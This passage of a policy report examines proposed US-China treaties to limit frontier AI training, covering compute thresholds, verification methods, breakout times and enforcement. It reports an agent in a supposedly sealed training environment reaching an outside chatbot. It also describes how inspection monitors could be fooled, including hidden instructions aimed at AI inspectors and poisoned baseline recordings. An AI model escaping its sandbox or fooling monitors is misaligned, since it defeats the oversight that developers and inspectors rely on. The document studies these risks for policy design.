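| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are far below the frontier. GPT-4's training passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a much cheaper model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous AI, and they think a ceiling set too high would be far more harmful than one set too low. They also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained at the ceiling would be more capable than one trained with the same compute today. The separate rule for existing models closes part of the gap that Kaplan found in perplexity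 limits.

Anyone who wanted to train a model in the middle band would have to hand over code, data and an estimate of the compute. US and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and a new technical body could pause it. The same body could authorise specialised projects, for instance in medicine.

The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would make up the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the rule would affect almost no household computers. At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower training limit of 10^22 operations and five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A small unregistered cluster could therefore do some training that should be monitored, but it would be nearly useless for a banned run unless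 its owner could link it to many others.

The most contentious part is a ban on some research. The treaty would restrict work on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training across distant computers. It would allow work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. Without a ban, the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. A single invention can also speed up this decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

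The US and China would hold the first seats on an executive council that decides unanimously. This reflects where power lies and means that few governments have to agree to change the rules. The technical body would update the thresholds, though council members could veto its changes, and its director could change key thresholds for up to 30 days in an emergency. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

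MIRI's treaty also covers the sabotage discussed in the previous section. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. They would have to explain themselves publicly, limit the damage to others and stop once the project stopped. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

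The unanimity rule seems to weaken all this between the US and China, where it matters most. The council must agree unanimously to approve short-notice inspections and confirm violations, so either country could apparently block a case against itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and threats to deal with the other, much as it would without a treaty. The council would work better against third countries.

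### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would sacrifice the benefits of better AI, give up the US technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and no government tolerates anything like that risk from nuclear power stations. If the chance were 0.1%, the case for stopping for decades would be much weaker, though not absurd. The proposal therefore depends on the same estimate of risk that separated racers from pausers in the earlier worked example.

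Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until AI becomes dangerous, as some critics prefer, because nobody can reliably predict when that will be, and more chips and secret facilities will exist by then. They also argue that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive checks. This is now a problem for the treaty itself, because AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic. The treaty's research ban would in principle apply to work by AI as well as by people, but rules aimed mainly at training would do little to detect research done by AI.

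A shorter pause might be enough if AI could solve the alignment problem for us. Scher and colleagues say such a plan could work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They agree that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer a pause of decades because they are unsure how long alignment will take and want other problems solved first, such as mass unemployment and concentrated power.

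Others favour building defences, as societies have done against most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would work against every new weapon, and suggest they might fail against biological weapons. Even where defences eventually work, attackers may have better tools for a while, before everyone has secured their systems.

Some also fear that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, since it would centralise computing and track researchers. The proposal acknowledges this danger but considers it smaller than the alternative, in which perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its owners. The surveillance, by contrast, would begin at once and might last for decades, so any treaty would need safeguards against abuse from the start.

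The most practical objection is that neither government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues agree and propose reaching one in stages. The US and China would begin with the commitment on cyberattacks, track their own chips and start research on verification. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, share information about their most powerful systems and notify each other before major training runs. Binding limits would follow once the two countries had jointly tested ways to verify them.

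Dividing the proposal into stages makes it much more realistic, and the early stages are worthwhile even if the later ones never happen. But a staged approach is hard to reconcile with the warning against waiting. The early stages would have to be in place before a rapid takeoff began, and the two governments would need to be ready to skip some stages.

### What can one developer or country stop alone?

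A company can pause without anyone's permission, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it did this because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

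In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models because an agent in a supposedly sealed environment had reached an outside chatbot over the internet. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It had also set its own agents to attack its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access.

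These pauses helped fix particular faults, but they were too short to solve alignment and did not bind anyone else. Pachocki had written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) adds that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Without such standards, a company that stops for long falls behind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month as OpenAI's second pause.

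Countries face the same difficulty over a longer period. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain only about six months, because the US lead is short. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is much longer than six months, but far short of the decades they want.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about the US slowing down alone, because Chinese labs would have less American work to copy and each further step needs several times as much compute. A rough calculation supports this for moderate limits. The Institute for Progress estimates that the 16-fold US advantage in chips is worth 13 months. If each doubling is worth the same, US labs that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months, leaving them with about half of today's lead. But if the US stopped completely,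 Chinese labs would eventually pass it, even if that took longer than six months.

A pause that outsiders cannot see does little to persuade a rival to pause too. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins.

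## How could each side check the other's compliance?

Nobody has yet had to verify a treaty limiting AI, but researchers have worked out in some detail how states might do it. Inspectors would need to confirm that a country had used its declared computing power as it claimed, and that it had no large undeclared stock.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, divides verification into four checks. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that the declaration is true and that the declared activity is allowed. To rule out undeclared computing, they must look for hidden work inside known data centres and for hidden data centres. A violator has to evade only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations on three of them and 30% on the fourth, a sensible violator would choose the fourth, and the whole system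 would catch only about 30% of violations.

Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of AI chips several months. This excludes universities and home computers, and lets inspectors tolerate some measurement error. But some proposed limits are stricter. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, an amount of computation that 1,000 H100s could perform in about a month.

### Six sources of evidence

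Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle, each could carry out all four checks without the others.

| Layer | What it observes | How a cheat might defeat it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data each chip runs | Break the chip's security, or tamper with its design | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or in and out of a cluster | Disguise the data or send it by another route | Prototypes |
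| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Make banned work look like permitted work | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Use a small, loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Train staff to lie consistently | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked systems | Tight secrecy and counterintelligence | Already exists |

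Features built into the chips would give the clearest view of what each side's chips are doing. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of everything the chip does. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced related features, and AISI has used some of them in a pilot to test AI models confidentially.

People keep breaking such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. The US and China would also each distrust chips designed by the other. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore think it would be easier to secure separate devices that monitor the chips from outside.

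Network taps are one such device. Taps on the links between individual chips would capture the most data, but those links carry about a terabyte per second, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less. Even there, the traffic could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors could store only samples or short summaries. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Ulyssean built a prototype in 2025 and the engineering firm Amodo built another in 2026.

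A simpler check could work for a data centre that only runs existing models. Training on many chips requires them to constantly exchange large updates, whereas inference (running a trained model to answer users) requires little more than text going in and out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing such a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. MIRI's experiments on AI chips have since confirmed that limits of this kind distinguish training from inference, and Amodo has built a prototype that enforces them. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

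### What a power sensor can detect

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports an encouraging result for analog sensors. A probe clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A detector that had learned only from permitted work (inference and idling) caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

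Earlier detectors also learned from examples of banned work. Kimpson reports that two were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests but did much worse against some disguises they hadn't seen before, with one catching only 43% of a disguised form of fine-tuning. A detector that flags anything unfamiliar should be harder to fool, because a cheater must closely imitate the declared work, not just avoid the usual signs of training.

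The new detector has a different weakness, because inspectors must first record the permitted work on the operator's own chips, and the operator could secretly train a model during the recording. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. This made the detector miss one kind of hidden training, without giving inspectors any sign of a problem. The study also used one chip and a very small model, and no operator tried to adapt to the detector.

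### What employees and spies can detect

The remaining layers rely on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so a large violation would normally have many witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to an inspectors' office, so that nobody could tell which employee had reported something. An employee who knew nothing of a violation might still notice that the company's declaration was false. Interviewers could also look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could investigate without the other state's consent, although third countries would struggle to check the agencies' reports.

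A small, loyal and closely watched team might defeat all three of these layers, so the layers are less independent than they appear. The problem would be worse in a rapid takeoff because AI systems would do most of the research and far fewer people would know about it. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. But the developer could remove that training, and then only a handful of people might witness the violation.

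### Following one data centre through an inspection

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and says it only runs existing, approved models there. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), another MIRI paper, describes how inspectors could check this without taking any of the company's data away.

Inspectors would count the chips and fit taps to the cables that connect each group of chips to the outside world. The taps would turn all the traffic into hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash alone. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the company would keep the traffic and a record of which hashes belonged to which request.

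Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The company would feed the data into a sealed auditing room inside its own building. The company would fail the audit if it couldn't produce the data or if the data gave a different hash. Otherwise, computers in the room would rerun the request on the declared model and compare the answers. The machine doing the rerun wouldn't have access to the company's declared answer, so even a compromised machine couldn't copy it.

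An honest company could still get a slightly different answer, because AI chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. Cankaya proposes that companies record the details that affect this order, such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic exactly for a small model, Qwen3 4B, but the software that does this still needs to become much faster.

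Inspectors wouldn't need to rerun many requests. If a fraction *p* of them break the rules and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a company that breaks the rules in 1% of requests. If it breaks them in only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. These numbers are the same for a data centre of any size, so inspectors need to check only a very small share of requests at a large one.

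But sampling covers only the traffic that passes through the taps, so a group of chips could train a model for weeks before anyone moved the result out. One countermeasure is to order the company to fill the chips' memory with random data periodically, which would erase a half-trained model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives. Amodo has begun testing the idea.

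Inspectors would also try to account for the chips' time by estimating how long the declared work should have taken on well-run chips and comparing this with the hours available. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 could be idle time or inefficiency. But those chip-hours would also be enough for a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

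A 10% gap would be hard to interpret, because AI chips run at anything from less than 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the work. Power sensors could narrow the gap, but if Kimpson's false alarm rate were typical, sensors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would need a much lower rate, or a way to ignore alarms that came from only a few chips.

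They would also need to agree in advance on what happens after an alarm. Cankaya notes that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, but that either side can cheat safely if inspectors accept every excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving on to closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties. Those steps seem sensible, but each takes time, and a rapid takeoff might not leave much.

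### Finding chips that nobody declared

The data centre in this example might pass every check while its owner trained a model somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should deal with this mainly by tracking chips, not by searching for secret buildings. A state could hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary factory, or spread the training across many small sites, but advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain that is easier to watch.

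Inspectors could track chips from the factories that make them. They would record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre, where cameras and repeat visits would confirm that it stayed until its owner destroyed it. Baker and colleagues think that checks on random samples would be enough and that buyers of small quantities could be exempt.

Chips could also report their own location. Trusted servers in known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. A reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would spare states many physical inspections, though it would reveal only a rough location. Each chip would also need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place.

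Chips that already exist are harder to track, because inspectors would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and visits to find them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. If inspectors failed to find 1% of a stock that size, 40,000 chips would be missing. If those were H100s, they could do about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training in a month, several times the level that GPT-4 passed in 2023. Random checks wouldn't reveal the missing chips, because inspectors can only sample chips on a list.

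Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make tracking easier by keeping AI chips in fewer countries. Smuggling makes it harder. A state that expected a treaty might also buy and hide chips before it signed, so starting to count chips early would be valuable even if the two sides had agreed on nothing else.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Model weights are among a company's most valuable assets and are easy to copy, so a government would be very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors connect their own computers to a machine that held them. But the inspectors couldn't trust an audit that ran entirely on the company's computers.

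Cankaya proposes putting at least three sets of computers in the sealed room, supplied by the company's side, the inspectors' side and a third party. Every set would receive the same data and run the same checks, and no result would leave the room unless their results matched. The result would be tiny, such as a list of hashes that had failed. Both sides would watch the cable that carried it out, and the inspectors would send questions in over a one-way link that couldn't carry data out.

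Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The two sides would need to inspect only simple parts together, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal into two cables. This is a great advantage, because proving that a complex chip has no hidden functions is extremely difficult. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip in a way that even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss.

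Some information could still leak if a rigged computer deliberately disagreed with the others. The resulting fault would give its owner the answer to one yes-or-no question. That would be too slow for stealing a model with billions of weights, but one answer might reveal whether a data centre was doing a particular kind of military work. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a limit for faults and investigate when it is reached.

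A sealed audit could therefore check that a military model complied with a rule without showing inspectors what the model was for. It couldn't hide the data centre's location or rough size from potential saboteurs. Baker and colleagues note that the US and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk with their nuclear bases, and they suggest deterrence and physical protection as remedies. States might prefer to exempt military data centres, but inspectors then couldn't account for all the chips, and a state could hide a banned project in an exempt data centre.

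Verification tools can also be used as weapons. Some proposals use chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission. This would make hidden data centres useless, but whoever controlled the permissions could switch off a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Alternatively, the inspected country could issue the permissions itself while inspectors watch, which would give the inspectors information but no veto.

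### Why cryptographic proof is too expensive

Cryptography offers a way to avoid the sealed room. With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can show that they ran a particular computation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. A company could attach a proof to each of its model's answers, and inspectors could check it in seconds without seeing the model's weights.

The proofs take far too long to produce. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, reports that one system took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. A modern AI chip normally produces one in about a hundredth of a second, so the proof took roughly 250,000 times as long. A more efficient system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a text of 2,048 tokens, which works out to about 108 proofs per chip per day. Cankaya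 considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. Proving all those requests at zkLLM's speed would take nearly 160 million chips.

Checking a random sample of requests takes much less computation than checking them all. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and that if none of them failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. But 0.028% of 17 billion is still almost 5 million requests a day. The calculation also assumes a model much smaller than today's best. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger.

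Faster methods usually give up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents one that prepares its evidence in milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. But it replaces the usual cryptographic guarantees with an assumption about how AI models behave, so a clever cheat might find a way around it. Specialised hardware could also help, although only three of the 20 designs reviewed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) had reported a test on machine learning. No proof would reveal a computation that the company never disclosed.

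### What states could do today

If the US and China wanted an agreement soon, they could start by declaring their data centres, letting inspectors count the chips and installing cameras. They could also set up whistleblower programmes and interviews, and their intelligence agencies would keep watching in any case. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. But they say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first. An early agreement would therefore have to be more intrusive than a later one, even though trust would be lowest at the start.

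Progress on the technical methods has been uneven. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises Amodo's status report on them. The algorithms for rerunning declared work have advanced considerably, but Amodo rates the security of the auditing computers, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as not on track. Nobody has started to test the rerunning method by hiring experts to attack it.

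This last gap is particularly serious. Baker and colleagues proposed a plausible answer to every form of cheating they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. A government won't stake its security on a system that only its designers have tried to break. The necessary tests look affordable. Baker and colleagues found that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one important family of monitoring devices, a tiny sum compared with the price of the chips those devices would monitor.

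Cankaya hopes that inspectors could build a complete system from existing parts and install it within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the chips it monitored. Nobody has shown that this is possible. The taps also have to cover every route out of a data centre, including radio signals and power lines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes taps that two distrustful sides could share, but it doesn't cover how to find undeclared chips or judge whether the recorded work was allowed. For the next few years, each side would probably have to rely mainly on chip counts and human sources.

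### When a verified rule misses its purpose

Baker and colleagues warn that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer. Inspectors could confirm that a company trained a model with fewer operations than the limit, and the model could still be dangerous. A model could also pass a required safety test because the test was poor.

A data centre allowed only to run existing models, for example, could obey that rule while thousands of copies of an approved model worked on AI research, and the company could save their discoveries for a later training run. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training a model and running one, because models spend much of that training generating attempts at problems, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

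To catch automated research, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read samples of the models' output inside the sealed room. A company might try to fool the AI inspectors with instructions hidden in the text. The inspectors would also often face difficult judgements, since the same code could serve a banned project or a permitted one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on research, including whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, but some aren't ready to use.

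Even a well-chosen rule would become less effective as better chips and algorithms made violations easier to hide. Baker and colleagues therefore don't think verification could keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced systems closely, so that societies have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

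## How fast could a country break an agreement and profit from it?

Breakout time is how long a party needs, from the start of a violation, to gain the capability the agreement forbids. Other parties can stop the violator only if they detect the violation, decide how to respond and act within that time. If breakout takes six months and detection takes three, the other parties have three months to decide and act.

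Past arms control allowed far more time. The US accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the missile in question. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that this was probably still soon enough, partly because Russia seems to have needed another two years to finish testing the missile.

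A state could break an AI agreement openly or secretly. In an open breakout, it expels the inspectors and uses all its chips, but everyone knows at once. In a hidden programme, it lets the inspectors stay and uses chips they don't know about. This is slower because the programme has fewer chips, but it may go unnoticed for a long time.

### How long would a banned training run take?

Suppose each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about half its peak speed. A training run of *C* operations on *N* chips then takes

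$$t = \frac{C}{5\times10^{14}\,N}\ \text{seconds}$$

The table applies this to the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty and to a run 100 times larger. The last column shows how long it would take, three years from now, to match the capability of today's 10^24 FLOP run if better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Same capability as 10^24 today, three years later |
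|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | 54 days |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years | 21 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 8 months | 2 hours |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 12 minutes |

An owner with 16 chips, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would need about four years to do a computation that a state could finish in 2.3 days if it seized a monitored data centre with 10,000 chips. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any large cluster within 12 hours. They might therefore arrive before the computation finished, but only if governments had already agreed to send them.

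Building superintelligence would probably take many experiments and a much larger training run than one that just passes this deliberately low ceiling. The real breakout time is therefore longer than the 10^24 column shows, but nobody knows by how much.

### Why better algorithms shorten a hidden breakout

After three years of threefold annual improvement, a run needs only 1/27 of the compute. For the run to still take the small owner four years, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to 0.6, so even a single H100 would need monitoring.

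Progress could also be faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, after only one year of progress, the 16-chip run would take 24 days.

This is why MIRI's draft limits research as well as training. A hidden programme would be short of chips, so it would gain the most from better algorithms. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues would also restrict monitored training runs to approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of banned research.

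Distributed training, in which distant computers work on the same model, would also weaken the chip limit. If someone could link 625 clusters of 16 chips, or 10,000 chips in total, without losing much speed, they could finish the four-year run in days without owning a cluster above the limit. AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on how to do this. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a competent state might disguise the traffic.

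### What happens if the chips stay in place?

Research limits do little about an open breakout by a state with millions of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in use might make breakout time too short. If states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft treaty instead leaves the chips in use so that people can keep using AI, even though this shortens breakout time. It would move the chips to fewer places so that other states can monitor them and disable them if necessary.

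The danger grows if states keep adding chips during a pause. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the US and China agree to a verified slowdown on the way to superintelligence (reported in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Plan A holds back software improvements while computing power continues to grow.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that these chips could fuel a much faster intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. Under Plan A, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The rule is rough, and training time or other bottlenecks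 could stop it from holding across a 10,000-fold increase. But even a much weaker effect would leave governments with far less time to respond.

Algorithms that are known but banned would make this worse. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned ones at once.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the same problem with a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheats at the start, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it has less and less to copy as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The two-year delay therefore leaves the leader less than half as long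 to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter the follower. In an illustrative example, the follower gets 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, and 1 if the leader catches it in time and the race resumes. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

$$1\times q + 3.2\,(1-q)$$

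This equals 2.5 when *q* is about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. At the start, a system that takes an average of 31 months to find a violation is enough. After two years it would have to average 15 months, and the extra monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side.

In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the leading country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. By comparison, Plan A calls for a five-year pause from 2035.

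These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's main calculation, a leader that ignores the cheating and restarts after 36 months still reaches the next major milestone first. The finding that the response time shrinks is firmer, because it holds whenever chips accumulate while AI capabilities stand still.

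Forethought tentatively prefers to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. This would prevent the build-up, and so protect better against an open breakout than a software freeze would. Governments could also add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built. But a chip freeze gives less protection against a hidden breakout, because better software is more likely to leak to hidden programmes. Forethought also thinks it is probably safer to make AI more capable with more chips than with new algorithms, because the resulting models may be easier to oversee.

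### When a violator needs no training run

All of these calculations assume a violator must train a new model. If a model that can do AI research already exists, the violator only has to run it. Barnett notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

The best open models take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a cluster small enough to escape MIRI's treaty could barely hold one. The cluster could support only a small research effort, but its owner could use it to find better algorithms for a later training run. A state running the same model on all its data centres could start an intelligence explosion immediately.

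Destroying the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Developers spread many copies across different machines during ordinary training and save more as training continues, so a government could delete all of them and still fail to convince its rival.

Barnett therefore thinks it would be far easier to prevent the training of such models than to contain them afterwards. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch what people do with models, including on small clusters. An agreement might ban AI research by AI or allow data centres to run only approved models.

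### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, examines whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. Barnett, who works at MIRI, identifies 15 ways they could lose this ability and judges how easily each could be reversed.

| What goes wrong | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| They lose track of hardware | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, more chip factories, ways around monitoring | They can repair faulty monitoring, but the rest is difficult |
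| Training limits stop working | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI, distributed training, failed research bans | Almost impossible for better algorithms and new kinds of AI; difficult for the others |
| Someone creates a catastrophically dangerous model | Training it, leaking it, or releasing one that can copy itself | Almost impossible |
| Restraint becomes politically harder | Dependence on AI, lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak deterrence, more countries at the frontier | Often possible, but dependence and geopolitical change are difficult |

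These problems can reinforce one another. Hidden chips are more dangerous when algorithms need fewer of them, and states are less willing to accept more intrusive inspections.

Barnett says there are no clear warning signs before a point of no return, and recommends acting early. That reasoning could justify almost any restriction at almost any time, since the danger might always be just ahead. But Barnett proposes steps much milder than a halt. Governments would track chips, develop monitoring technology, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and open talks between the US and China.

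Another recommendation, to keep chip production concentrated, would be harder for China to accept. Concentration would make new chips easier to track, but Barnett proposes to maintain it partly through export controls on chip-making equipment, which also keep China dependent on foreign suppliers.

### What could other states do to a violator?

States could begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. These are the least dangerous responses, but they take time to work, and cutting off new chips would leave a violator with the ones it already has. In most arms control, other states can still punish a violator after it has cheated successfully. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a state that completed a takeoff might be able to withstand any later punishment, so a response would have to stop the project before it succeeded.

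Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects great powers to face little material punishment for breaking an agreement unless states can shut down each other's chips. Complaints could go to the United Nations Security Council, but the US and China both have a veto there. The main consequence of a violation would then be a damaged reputation. That matters most to a state that still expects to trade with others, and Finke is unsure whether such trade would still be worthwhile with advanced AI.

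A state might also leave an agreement legally. Finke recommends four months' notice, much less than the year in MIRI's draft. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to let members respond if an outsider suddenly begins to catch up. Four months would be less useful against a departing member that already had the chips, unless it had to keep following the rules and give up its dangerous capacity during the notice period.

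The compliant states could also resume their own AI development. The violator would then face competition, but this would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

More forceful responses include disabling the violator's chips remotely, sabotaging its data centres and bombing them. Plan A prepares for this by making each side's computing power easy for the other to destroy. Forethought describes an arrangement in which almost all US data centres are in Mongolia and their chips need regular permission from China to keep running. China's data centres are in Canada, and their chips need permission from the US. If either side detected a violation, it would withhold permission and destroy the other's data centres.

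Even this could be too slow, because a violator might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, prepare troops to defend its data centres, and copy its model weights elsewhere before the attack. The arrangement also becomes more complicated when a third power catches up. For example, if some European data centres were within reach of the US and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe on its own.

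### Would anyone believe the threats?

Forethought is most worried that a state would choose not to carry out its threat. If the US cheated and China could destroy the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. It might also have to attack chip factories and automated industry to stop the US from rebuilding, at enormous economic cost to both countries.

Retaliating could even leave China further behind. Under Plan A, the US would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. The two would also keep older chips in protected storage, and the US would own 80% of these and China 8%. If they destroyed everything outside storage, the US would go from having less than twice as much computing power as China to having ten times as much. China would have a strong reason to race instead of retaliating, and the US would know this.

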